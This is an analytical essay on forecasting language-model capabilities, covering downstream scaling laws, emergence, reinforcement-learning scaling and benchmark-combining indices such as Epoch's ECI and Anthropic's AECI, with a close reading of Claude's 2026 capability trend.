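Forecasting accuracy may not require two steps. When Bhagia and colleagues predicted accuracy directly from model size and data, the average error was more than 30 points. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, had more success by fitting a power law to the logarithm of accuracy and holding the ratio of data to parameters fixed. In their tests at Apple, on models of up to 17 billion parameters, this extrapolated better than the two-step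 method, whose errors compound. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, replaced the formula with a neural network trained to continue a model's accuracy curve from its scores so far and its losses on individual tokens. The network's average error over 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for S-shaped scaling laws.

### Why many scores resist prediction

Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict largely because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) tracked individual questions from twelve benchmarks across five families of open models. For about 90% of the questions in ARC Challenge, the log-probability of the correct answer correlated with compute at above 0.75. That share fell to 40% when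 they rescaled the probabilities so that the listed options added up to one. Marking each answer as right or wrong lowered the correlations further.

For example, suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.2% and the most likely wrong option 0.1%. (The rest goes to all the other text it could write.) A larger model gives them 1.0% and 1.2%. The correct answer is now five times as likely, so the task loss is much lower, but the model gets the question wrong. Forecasting the score therefore also requires predicting the probabilities of the wrong options, which the scaling laws for loss don't cover. Schaeffer and colleagues also tried the Brier score, which gives credit according to the probabilities, but it didn't restore the lost correlation.

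These results are about single questions. Averaging over a whole benchmark removes some of the noise, but plenty remains. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to check whether performance rose smoothly as pretraining loss fell. It did on 18 of them, or 39%. On the other 28, performance got worse as models grew, improved and then declined, stayed flat and then rose sharply, showed no trend, or was too noisy to show a clear one.

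Lourie and colleagues also found that details of the set-up can change the conclusion. Developers who compare two sets of training data need to measure loss on the same text. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, one training set looked better when Lourie and colleagues measured loss on web text, and the other looked better when they measured it on computer code. Performance on CommonsenseQA improved predictably with scale in one study but rose and fell in another that used fewer answer options.

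The 39% may understate the share of abilities that are predictable in principle, since some tasks may have looked irregular because the models covered too narrow a range of losses. BoolQ, for example, showed no trend in one set of models but did in another with a wider range. Lourie and colleagues also say that their result concerns current practice and that better methods may overcome the problem. Bhagia and colleagues, however, chose their benchmarks partly for low noise, so their errors of about four points are probably smaller than a developer would get on an arbitrary task.

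Post-training adds another source of variation, since companies can turn similar base models into very different products. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) therefore forecasts a boundary, which is the score a developer can realistically reach after post-training, given the compute it spent on pretraining. The boundary is an S-shaped function of the logarithm of compute. On models outside the fitted data, its calibration error was 2.2%, compared with 3.6% for a baseline that did not use compute. The boundary does not predict the score that a particular developer's recipe will achieve.

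### Emergent abilities

Some abilities seem to appear suddenly, which makes them the hardest to forecast. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if it appears only in larger models and could not have been predicted by extrapolating from smaller ones. In one example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on simple arithmetic over several orders of magnitude of compute, then improved sharply at about $2\times10^{22}$ FLOP.

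Another example, which misled experts, is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one worked example. GPT-3's developers suspected the architecture or the training objective and suggested trying a different kind of model, but Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same basic design and more compute.

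In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that such jumps can be a "mirage". As *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) relays their claim, scoring rules that are nonlinear or all-or-nothing produce the jumps, while continuous measures of the same models show smooth and predictable change. The arithmetic behind this is the same as in OpenAI's coding forecast. Take an answer of 40 tokens that counts only if every token is right:

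| Average loss per token | Chance of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.03% |
| 0.1 | 2% |
| 0.05 | 14% |
| 0.025 | 37% |

The loss halves from each model to the next. But a tester who makes 100 attempts with each model will probably see no correct answers from the first, a couple from the second, and then enough from the third to look like a sudden new ability.

Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. On six of their tasks, the loss improved even among small models whose scores were flat. They thought the explanation was incomplete, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where the model doesn't have to get a long sequence of tokens right. They also couldn't predict from the smooth loss at what scale the score would start to rise.

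Later evidence is mixed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) applied two continuous measures to MMLU and to C-Eval, another multiple-choice benchmark. Performance still improved only after the pretraining loss had fallen below a threshold. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that results can fall into two clusters depending on the random seed, the arbitrary starting point of training. An average that rises gradually may therefore hide jumps in individual runs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported cases but not others, since researchers also see sharp transitions in continuous measures, in the loss on single examples and in models' internal representations. It leaves open which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in how the model works.

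The existence of a smooth measure may not help much with forecasting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that researchers may identify the smooth measure only after they have seen the ability appear. It adds that people usually care about the nonlinear measure, such as whether a program runs, and may not be able to predict it from the smooth one. OpenAI could forecast performance on part of HumanEval because it already had the problems and knew it wanted to measure coding, but it could not have done so for an ability nobody had thought to test.

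### Reinforcement learning

Developers have been putting much more compute into reinforcement learning, but they have had less to guide them than in pretraining. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, set out to supply a scaling law for it. They trained models on mathematics problems and fitted an S-shaped curve to the pass rate:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

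$R_0$ is the pass rate before reinforcement learning, and $R_C$ is the pass rate after training with compute $C$. $A$ is the ceiling the model would approach with unlimited compute. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises.

In the main test, researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). They fitted a performance curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extended it to the end. For a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, they fitted a curve to the first 16,000 hours and extended it to 45,000. Both models' actual results stayed close to the extended curves. Three separate runs of the same recipe gave performance ceilings that agreed to within about 0.02.

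This is a weaker achievement than the forecast of GPT-4's loss. Khatri and colleagues predicted the second half of a run from its first half, whereas OpenAI predicted a run from much smaller ones. The curve also flattens as it nears the ceiling, which makes the end easy to predict. If the pass rate starts at 0.20, the ceiling is 0.60, the midpoint is at 4,000 GPU-hours and $B$ is 1, the pass rate is 0.57 after 50,000 GPU-hours and 0.585 after 100,000. Someone who forecast no further improvement after 50,000 GPU-hours would have been nearly right. The real curves may have been steeper at that point, but predicting the flat part of any such curve is a weak test of a forecasting method.

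| Forecast | Compute of the final model, relative to the largest run or part of a run used | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's loss (OpenAI) | at least 10,000 times | very close |
| GPT-4's pass rate on part of HumanEval (OpenAI) | at least 1,000 times | close, except on the easiest problems |
| Llama 3 on ARC Challenge (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*) | 3,800 times | slightly too low |
| 13-billion-parameter model on eight benchmarks (Bhagia and colleagues) | about 200 times | off by 4.2 points on average |
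| 8-billion-parameter model in reinforcement learning (Khatri and colleagues) | 2 times | close |

Khatri and colleagues also measured the pass rate on problems they had held back from the training set. Scores on other benchmarks don't always rise with it. In runs that used small batches of problems, those scores stalled while the pass rate kept rising.

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody can reliably estimate the ceiling of an S-curve until the run is long enough to flatten. They instead fitted a straight line in the logarithm of compute, which describes only the stretch before that. To keep costs down, they used chess. They pretrained small models on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning about moves, and then ran reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. The pretraining loss was a good predictor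 of how many puzzles a model would solve after a given amount of reinforcement learning, and models with more pretraining also improved faster. They saw the same pattern in a billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text. The pattern may not hold for frontier models, which are far larger, but if it does, a developer could forecast the pretraining loss and use it to forecast the result of reinforcement learning.

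Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested how well fitted curves predict later stages of training and found that the accuracy of the predictions depends on the training data and the kind of task. They also ran reinforcement learning on two open models, Qwen and Gemma, with the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. Developers may therefore learn little about a model's other abilities from a good forecast of its performance in the subject they train it on.

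Longer-range forecasts are possible in simpler settings. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) predicted results in two computer games, Starpilot and Craftax, for runs with up to a hundred times as much compute as those the predictions were based on. The choice of measure mattered here too. Elo scores, relative ratings best known from chess, were much more predictable than the average reward per game.

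### GPT-4.5 and Llama 4 Behemoth

A developer can forecast the loss correctly and still get a disappointing model. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI called Orion internally, seems to be such a case. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI discontinued it even though its technical improvements were consistent with scaling laws. On this account, the scaling law held, but the expectation that the improvement would be worth the cost was wrong. A chart of forecast and actual loss, like the one OpenAI published for GPT-4, would be stronger evidence that the scaling law held.

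This outcome is unsurprising given the formula for loss. In the example with $E$ at 1.7, going from $10^{23}$ to $10^{24}$ FLOP lowers the loss from 2.41 to 2.33. The developer pays for ten times as much compute, and if it spends some of that on a larger model, every answer also costs more to produce. Whether users notice the difference depends on whether a small drop in loss raises the score much on their tasks, and on what else they can use. If Mowshowitz is right that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning models, a better base model was competing with a cheaper way to get better answers.

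Meta previewed Llama 4 Behemoth in April 2025, while it was still in training, and then delayed its release amid press reports that staff doubted whether it improved enough on earlier models. Without a public forecast of its loss, outsiders can't tell whether the loss was worse than Meta expected or whether training went as planned and still produced a model that wasn't worth releasing. A worse loss than forecast would point to a fault in the data, code or settings.

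## How are hundreds of test scores combined into one number?

A developer comparing models released years apart usually has scores from different tests. The tests that suit this year's models were far too hard for models from a few years ago, and today's models score near the maximum on the tests those older models took. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that OpenAI's original GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was substantially more capable.

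Designers can make an evaluation last longer by varying the difficulty of its questions, but this makes the results noisier. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a thousand questions of similar difficulty pick up small differences between models, but only over a narrow range of capability. Spreading those questions over a wider range leaves few at each level of difficulty.

Ho and colleagues instead link many overlapping evaluations. Their method estimates each model's capability and each evaluation's difficulty on one scale.

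### From one question to a whole evaluation

The method is a form of item response theory, which comes from educational testing. Examiners use it to compare students who took different exams. Each student has an ability, each question has a difficulty, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between the two. Ho and colleagues apply the same idea to a model's average score on a whole evaluation:

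$$\text{expected score} = \sigma\big(\alpha(C-D)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

$C$ is the model's capability, $D$ is the evaluation's difficulty, and $\alpha$ is its steepness. The logistic function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

The formula is easier to understand in terms of odds. If $s$ is the expected score, then

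$$\frac{s}{1-s}=e^{\alpha(C-D)}$$

so each extra point of capability multiplies the odds of success by $e^{\alpha}$, however hard the evaluation is. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, ten extra points multiply the odds by about 2.7. How much this changes the score depends on where the model starts:

| Difficulty of the evaluation | Score at $C=150$ | Score at $C=160$ |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 98.2% | 99.3% |
| 145 | 62% | 82% |
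| 165 | 18% | 38% |

Someone who followed only the easiest of these evaluations would conclude that progress had almost stopped.

The steepness depends on how much the tasks in an evaluation differ in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, models go from failing nearly all of them to solving nearly all of them over a short stretch of the scale. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, the score rises from 5% to 95% over about 29 points on the scale. Epoch AI, the research institute where Ho works, finds that the best models have recently gained about 14 points a year on its scale, so they would go from 5% to 95% on an evaluation like this in about two years.

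### Fitting an incomplete table

Capability, difficulty and steepness can't be observed directly, so they must be inferred from scores alone. The scores form a table with a row for each model and a column for each evaluation. Most of the cells are empty, but the table is still usable because different models have taken some of the same evaluations.

Suppose an early model scores 50% on an easy evaluation, a middle model scores 88% on the easy evaluation and 27% on a hard one, and a late model scores 73% on the hard one. Both evaluations have a steepness of 0.1. The early model's 50% puts it level with the easy evaluation, and the middle model's 88% puts it 20 points higher. The middle model's 27% on the hard evaluation puts it 10 points below that evaluation, and the late model's 73% puts it 10 points above. So the late model is 40 points above the early one, although they have no test in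 common.

If the hard evaluation had a steepness of 0.2, the last two steps would be 5 points each and the gap would be 30 points. The gap therefore depends heavily on the steepness, and estimating the steepness requires several models whose capabilities are also constrained by other tests.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 evaluations, which fills about a fifth of the table. They left out models with three scores or fewer. A computer then searched for the values that minimize the squared differences between actual and expected scores:

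$$\sum_{(m,b)}\Big(s_{mb}-\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)\big)\Big)^2$$

Here $s_{mb}$ is the score of model $m$ on evaluation $b$. The sum covers only the filled cells, so an empty cell doesn't count as a zero. The fit has 253 free parameters, includes a small penalty that discourages extreme values, and takes a few seconds. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a newer version that adds Bayesian modelling, which gives a range of plausible values instead of only the best one.

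The fit uses neither release dates nor training compute, so if capability turns out to rise steadily over time, that trend was not built into the fit.

The scores alone can't determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding 50 to every capability and difficulty leaves all the expected scores unchanged, and so does doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every steepness. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the difficulty of WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common sense, at 0 and its steepness at 1, which gave GPT-5 a capability of 2.65. Epoch's public version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These numbers are conventions, so GPT-5's 15% higher score doesn't mean it is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

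Ho and colleagues checked how well one number per model reproduces the scores. The formula explained 81% of the variation on average on evaluations with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25.

### Anthropic's version

Anthropic adapted Epoch's method for its internal index, the AECI, which it introduced with Mythos Preview. The index then covered about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and the hundreds of evaluations that Anthropic tracks. If a model can run with or without step-by-step reasoning, Anthropic treats each configuration as a separate model.

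Anthropic fits the public and internal scores together, but only a few models and evaluations connect the two sets. An error in one of these shared scores could move a whole block of the table up or down relative to the rest, so comparisons between Claude models are probably safer than comparisons between a Claude model and a competitor's. Anthropic gave its index a different name because AECI values aren't comparable with ECI values.

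To calculate the error bars, Anthropic refits the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the evaluations, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. A wide range means a model's value depends heavily on which tests are included. But the range doesn't account for biases that the tests share. If the whole suite leans towards coding, nearly every random 80% of it will too.

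For the trend line, Anthropic takes the best configuration of each of its models and drops any model that did not set a new high. This keeps small, cheap models from pulling the line down, but leaves few data points. It also slightly favours models that scored too high by chance, because those that scored too low may be dropped.

### The slope ratio

To detect a change of pace, Anthropic splits the frontier at one model, called the breakpoint, and fits a straight line to each part. The slope ratio is

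$$\text{slope ratio}=\frac{\text{points per year after the breakpoint}}{\text{points per year before it}}$$

A ratio of 1 means the pace has not changed, and a ratio of 2 means it has doubled. Anthropic calculates the ratio for three breakpoints, the three models before the latest one.

The choice of breakpoint can change the ratio a great deal. Suppose a company has released six frontier models at six-month intervals, with values of 120, 124, 128, 132, 136 and 146. The early slope is 8 points a year wherever the breakpoint is. If the breakpoint is the fifth model and counts towards both lines, the late slope is 20 and the ratio is 2.5. Moving the breakpoint to the fourth model lowers the ratio to 1.75, and moving it to the third lowers it to 1.45. The highest ratio is also the most sensitive to error in a single value, because its late line runs through only two models. If the latest model's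 true value were 141, that ratio would fall to 1.25. For Mythos Preview, the ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on the breakpoint.

Ho and colleagues use a similar test but have a computer find the breakpoint, and they count a ratio above a set threshold as an acceleration. They tried it on simulated data. With moderate noise, it usually detected a real doubling of the pace within two or three months. But when the simulated pace had not changed, the test still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period covered. They recommend it for flagging possible accelerations for further investigation. Anthropic's procedure won't have exactly the same false-alarm rate, but it has little protection against false alarms because there are so few models on the frontier.

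Anthropic ran two checks of its own. It did ablations, removing families of evaluations or groups of models from the index and recalculating the slope ratio, which it describes as relatively stable. It also did a walk-forward analysis, refitting the index at each past release date using only the data that existed then. This tests whether every new model looked like a break in the trend when it came out, in which case an apparent break at the latest model would mean little. The system card gives no figures for either check, so outsiders can't judge how stable the ratio is.

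### Too few hard evaluations

The index is least certain for the newest models, which are the ones people most want to know about. For small errors, the formula gives

$$\Delta C\approx\frac{\Delta s}{\alpha\,s(1-s)}$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.1, an error of one percentage point in the score shifts the capability estimate by 0.4 points if the model scores 50% and by about 10 points if it scores 99%. A few wrong answers in the official answer key could cause such an error.

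Anthropic found that most of its evaluations were below Mythos Preview's ability level, so the error bars on the model's score were quite large. Adding more easy tests would hardly narrow them. Ho and colleagues see the opposite problem with new evaluations. Most models still score near zero on these, and the fit probably overestimates the tests' difficulty.

### The choice of evaluations

Anthropic calls the selection of evaluations its greatest uncertainty. Another reasonable selection could give Mythos Preview's strengths more or less weight. Anthropic used the mix of evaluations it regularly tracks, which keeps it from picking tests to suit a result. But it acknowledges that this mix also has a selection effect.

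Near-duplicate evaluations also distort the index, because the fit treats each one as separate evidence. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one evaluation into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight without adding information. Item response theory normally avoids this by working with individual questions, but Ho and colleagues used whole evaluations because question-level results are often unavailable.

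When the index was refitted 100 times with random sets of evaluations dropped, the estimated yearly rise mostly stayed within about a fifth of its usual value. This is fairly reassuring about the long-run slope, but less so about a slope ratio, which can depend on one or two models.

Companies may also train their models to do well on the evaluations they advertise. To test for this, Ho and colleagues compared evaluations on which at least one large developer had published its scores with evaluations on which none had. Models looked 0.12 units more capable on the published ones, on a scale where the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year, but the difference was not statistically significant. This doesn't rule the problem out, because publishing a score is only a rough sign that a developer trained for the test.

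Epoch AI accepts that such training can inflate its index. It sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, do more of it. If so, those models are further behind than they look. Developers may also report only their favorable scores, so Epoch runs many evaluations itself and uses independent leaderboards, which publish results whether or not they are favorable. When readers of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* asked about the choice and weighting of benchmarks, Epoch said it planned to let users select their own subset.

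### One number for many skills

The formula assumes that a more capable model is better at everything, apart from noise. Ho and colleagues show that this assumption fails on some tests. On SWE-bench Verified, the software repair test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall capability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis by Epoch's Greg Burnham, who found that two dimensions account for most of the variation in benchmark scores. One is roughly the general capability that the index measures. He called the other "Claudiness", meaning good at coding but weak at vision and mathematics.

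Epoch warns that a highly specialized model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its field. It also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and computer security.

*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, replaces the single capability with four: fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-answering tests. It includes human test-takers as well as AI models. No single ranking can fit both, because most people find abstract puzzles easy and do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many AI models show the opposite pattern.

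The four-axis version predicted scores left out of the fit much better than a single axis did. Some of this advantage probably comes from the human test-takers, so the comparison overstates how poorly one axis describes AI models on their own. The data were also too sparse to identify four skills without added assumptions. Only 6% of the table had entries, and repeated runs produced different axes until the researchers assumed, for example, that each release in a model family tends to improve on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups and some older models differently. A single number leaves out real differences between models, but public data aren't yet sufficient to describe those differences with much confidence.

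### Values that change without a new test

Because every score influences every estimate, a model's value can change even if nobody has retested it. Ho and colleagues' main fit used data from 2023 onwards and gave capabilities of 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5. When they added older data, the values became 1.62 and 2.61, which shrank the gap between the two models by about 6%.

Epoch AI left models from before 2023 out of its public index for a related reason. It has few scores for them and thought the noisy estimates could mislead people. The index does include old, saturated evaluations such as GSM8K and WinoGrande, which help link weaker models to newer ones.

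Anyone tracking the index over time should therefore take all values from the same fit. If a new model's value comes from this month's fit and its predecessor's from last year's, the refit may account for part of the difference.

### Does a straight line mean equal steps?

According to Epoch AI, the scale is linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that nothing in the data supports this. He accepts that a higher score usually means a better model, but he objects to comparing the sizes of the gaps between scores. Claims that progress is steady or has sped up depend on that comparison.

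He argues in part that the size of a step depends on the S-shaped curve that Epoch chose. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, the logistic curve makes a rise from 98.2% to 99.3% worth 10 points and a rise from 50% to 62% worth 5. A straight line with the same slope in the middle would make the first rise worth less than half a point and leave the second at about 5. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted their data as well as the logistic curve did, so the scores can't be used to tell which curve is right.

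Lewis considers this problem relatively minor, and he is probably right. Most of the information comes from evaluations on which a model scores in the middle of the range, where the two curves nearly agree. A different curve could change the size of a particular step but would leave the overall trend much the same.

People's impressions don't match the scale very well either. In the fit with older data, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 was about 1.0, compared with about 0.6 between GPT-3 and GPT-4, although many people were more impressed by the earlier jump. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later jump less noticeable, or that the sparse early data distorted the fit. Lewis thinks the mismatch needs no explanation because the sizes of the gaps were products of the method.

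When the ECI launched, a 5-point gain roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a skilled human) that a model completes at a stated success rate. If that relationship holds, a 15-point gain means a model can do tasks about eight times as long, and linear growth on the ECI corresponds to exponential growth in task length. Epoch acknowledges that the things people care about need not be linear in ECI.

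Lewis's more serious objection is that evaluations change along with the models. Designers write new evaluations to tell the latest models apart, and he found that those released since 2024 are on average about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. The formula allows for differences in steepness, but only if every evaluation follows a curve of the same basic shape. If the estimated steepness is wrong, progress can seem to speed up when it has not. In the example with three models, mistaking a steepness of 0.2 for 0.1 doubles the gap between the middle and late models from 10 points to 20.

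The subjects of the tests have also changed. Many newer tests cover mathematics, coding and problems with several steps. They appeared at about the same time as reasoning models, which developers train to solve such problems. If more of the tests measure what the newest models do best, the index will rise faster even if the models' other abilities improve at the old rate. Lewis thinks this may explain some of the acceleration that Epoch found in 2024, but he calls his evidence far from conclusive. Scores on the older tests may seem to rise more slowly only because most of the models tested on them already scored near the top.

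## What trend do the numbers show from one model to the next?

Anthropic's models rose on the company's own index by about 14 to 16 points a year until February 2026. In April, Claude Mythos Preview scored well above that trend, and later models have improved from the higher level at roughly the same pace as before. On public measures, the pace of improvement changed earlier, in 2024, when developers began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

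### The line before Mythos Preview

Anthropic anchors its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130. At a rise of 14 points a year, a model released in February 2026 would score about 153, which is roughly where Anthropic's chart places Claude Opus 4.6, released that month. Only a few models define the trend line, but Anthropic considers the trend steady enough that a meaningful departure from it would be visible.

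The slope is less certain than Anthropic's chart suggests. In the version published with Mythos Preview on 7 April, the early part of the line rises by 15.5 or 15.7 points a year, depending on where that part is taken to end. Nine days later, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a line through the eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6 and got a slope of 13.6 points a year. Some drift between refits is normal, but this difference is about a seventh of the slope, and it matters because every later claim about a change of pace uses the slope as its baseline.

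### The jump in April 2026

With the breakpoint at Opus 4.5, from November 2025, Anthropic's line rises by 15.5 points a year before the breakpoint and 28.8 after it. The ratio of the two slopes is 1.86, the lowest of the ratios for Mythos Preview. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, the line rises by 15.7 points a year before and 67.4 after, a ratio of 4.3.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview two months after Opus 4.6. Readers of the card soon calculated that at the larger ratio, 4.3 times the usual pace, those two months would equal more than eight months of progress. The model's height above the old trend line gives a slightly smaller figure of about seven months. The Opus 4.7 card puts Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the line, which at 13.6 points a year is about five months of progress on top of the two that had passed.

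Both figures show a big improvement, but a rate measured over two months depends heavily on the dates. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, 19 days after the launch of Opus 4.6. If the company had released the model that day with the same score, the late line would have risen by more than 150 points a year and the ratio would have been above ten, even though the model would have been no better.

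Anthropic is not entirely consistent about how robust the bend is. It describes the slope ratio as relatively stable in its ablations, but writes in the conclusion to the same chapter that the size of the bend "varies significantly" with the changes it made to the data and the method. The safest reading is probably that the bend's direction was stable but its size was not, which would make the two statements compatible. Anthropic also said in April that it did not know whether the new slope would continue.

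### Opus 4.7 and the old line

The first evidence on that question came from Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released nine days after announcing Mythos Preview. Anthropic's Sonnet models are cheaper and less capable than its Opus models, and the Mythos class, which began with Mythos Preview, ranks above Opus. Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 point above the old line, well within the error bars.

This became the standard reply to the claim of eight months' progress in two months. If Anthropic had found a faster way to improve models in general, one might expect its new Opus model to have benefited too. Mowshowitz concludes in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that Mythos Preview is above the trend because it is larger and can use its extra size. On this view, the 5.8 points roughly measure what Anthropic gained by moving to a bigger class of model, and the older classes are still on the old trend line.

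The reply is good evidence against a sudden general speed-up by April, but we can infer little from it about the months that followed. Developers decide much of how to train a model well before its release, so Anthropic may have had no time to apply what it learned from Mythos Preview to a model that came out nine days later.

Opus 4.8, released in May, fitted the same pattern. Anthropic estimated its value from only 11 evaluations, compared with 25 for previous launches, and recalculated the two April models on the same 11. Opus 4.7 came to 154.1, Opus 4.8 to 155.5 and Mythos Preview to 158.3. The gap of 4.2 points between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview is close to the 4.5 implied by their distances from the old line in April, so the size of the jump doesn't seem to depend much on which of these tests Anthropic used. (The smaller set may be part of the larger one, which would make the agreement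 less impressive.)

In July, Claude Opus 5 became what Anthropic calls the first Opus model above the trend, and its value was nominally the highest the company had measured. This makes size less likely to explain the whole pattern. Either Opus 5 is much larger than earlier Opus models, or Anthropic found a way to bring most of the improvement to a smaller class of model within about three months.

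### The series up to September

Anthropic has reported most of these models more than once, and the values differ between reports:

| Model | Release (2026) | May, 11 evaluations | July fit | September fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | April | 154.1 | | |
| Mythos Preview | April | 158.3 | | |
| Opus 4.8 | May | 155.5 | | |
| Mythos 5 | June | | 161.3 | 159.46 |
| Opus 5 | July | | 162.1 | 160.73 |
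| Mythos 5.1 | September | | | 161.98 |

Only values in the same column are comparable. In the September fit, Mythos 5.1 is 1.25 points ahead of Opus 5. Comparing Mythos 5.1's September value with Opus 5's July value would wrongly suggest that Anthropic's best model had become slightly worse. The refit lowered Opus 5 by 1.4 points and Mythos 5 by 1.8, both more than the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic correctly notes that such shifts are well within its error bars, but that is mostly because the error bars are so wide.

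More testing has not narrowed the 95% intervals so far. Between July and September, the number of evaluations behind Mythos 5's value rose from 67 to 97, yet its interval widened from 8.1 points to 9.2. Opus 5's interval also widened slightly, although its evaluations increased from 40 to 64. Many of the added tests may have been too easy to help measure models at this level.

Anthropic also has to decide which models count as the frontier. In July it plotted Opus 5 as a non-frontier point and left the slope ratios unchanged, because Opus 5's lead over Mythos 5 was far too small to be statistically meaningful. By September it was calling Opus 5 its previous frontier. Both descriptions are defensible, and the choice hardly moves the trend line because the scores differ by about a point. It could matter more for a slope ratio if the line for the later period is fitted to just two or three models.

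Models with the same value on the index can also differ a lot in practice. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 were statistically indistinguishable on the index. Before releasing Opus 5, Anthropic asked both models to plan and carry out a protein-design campaign with a budget of $10,000 and 24 hours. They had to design 30 proteins that bind to GDF-8, a muscle-regulating protein, but not to the nearly identical GDF-11. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, ranked and checked. An early snapshot of Opus 5 had two attempts. In one, it gave up on distinguishing the two target proteins and delivered 17 unranked designs. In the other, it delivered nothing and was silent for the last eight hours. Three runs are too few to settle anything, but Anthropic took them as a sign of a real difference because Opus 5 kept getting stuck checking its own work.

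### One jump or a steeper line?

In the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic interprets the series as showing a "one-time event that shifted the entire trend line upward". Alternatively, the pace of improvement may have increased in April and stayed high.

The slope ratio is a poor way to decide between these, because a single jump also raises it. Suppose that progress continues at 13.6 points a year forever, apart from one jump of 5.8 points just after the breakpoint. If the late line is drawn from the breakpoint to the newest model, the ratio falls slowly towards 1:

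| Months since the breakpoint | Rise without the jump | Rise with the jump | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 | 8.1 | 3.6 |
| 7 | 7.9 | 13.7 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 13.6 | 19.4 | 1.4 |
| 24 | 27.2 | 33.0 | 1.2 |

A lasting doubling of the pace would keep the ratio at 2. Under the other explanation, the ratio would have been 1.7 in September 2026, seven months after Opus 4.6. Anthropic's data can't distinguish 1.7 from 2.

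A better comparison leaves out the jump and uses only what came after it. In the September fit, Anthropic's best value rose from 159.46 for Mythos 5 in June to 161.98 for Mythos 5.1. That is 2.5 points in about twelve weeks, or roughly 11 points a year. The old pace of 14 points a year would have produced a rise of 3.2 points over the same period, and twice that pace would have produced 6.4. The observed rise is therefore close to what Anthropic's reading predicts, though a little below it.

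The uncertainty in each value makes a change of pace hard to measure. Anthropic's interval for Mythos 5.1 runs from 158.20 to 169.00. Those 10.8 points equal about nine months of progress at the old rate, and Anthropic is trying to measure a change over three months. The interval extends 3.8 points below the estimate and 7.0 above it, so the true value could more easily be far above the estimate than far below it.

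These intervals probably overstate the uncertainty in a comparison between two Claude models. A random subset of the evaluations that raises Mythos 5.1's value will often raise Mythos 5's too, so the difference between them should vary less than either value alone. The errors don't cancel completely, though, because Mythos 5's value is based on 97 evaluations and Mythos 5.1's on 46. Anthropic could publish an interval for the difference, which would be much more useful here.

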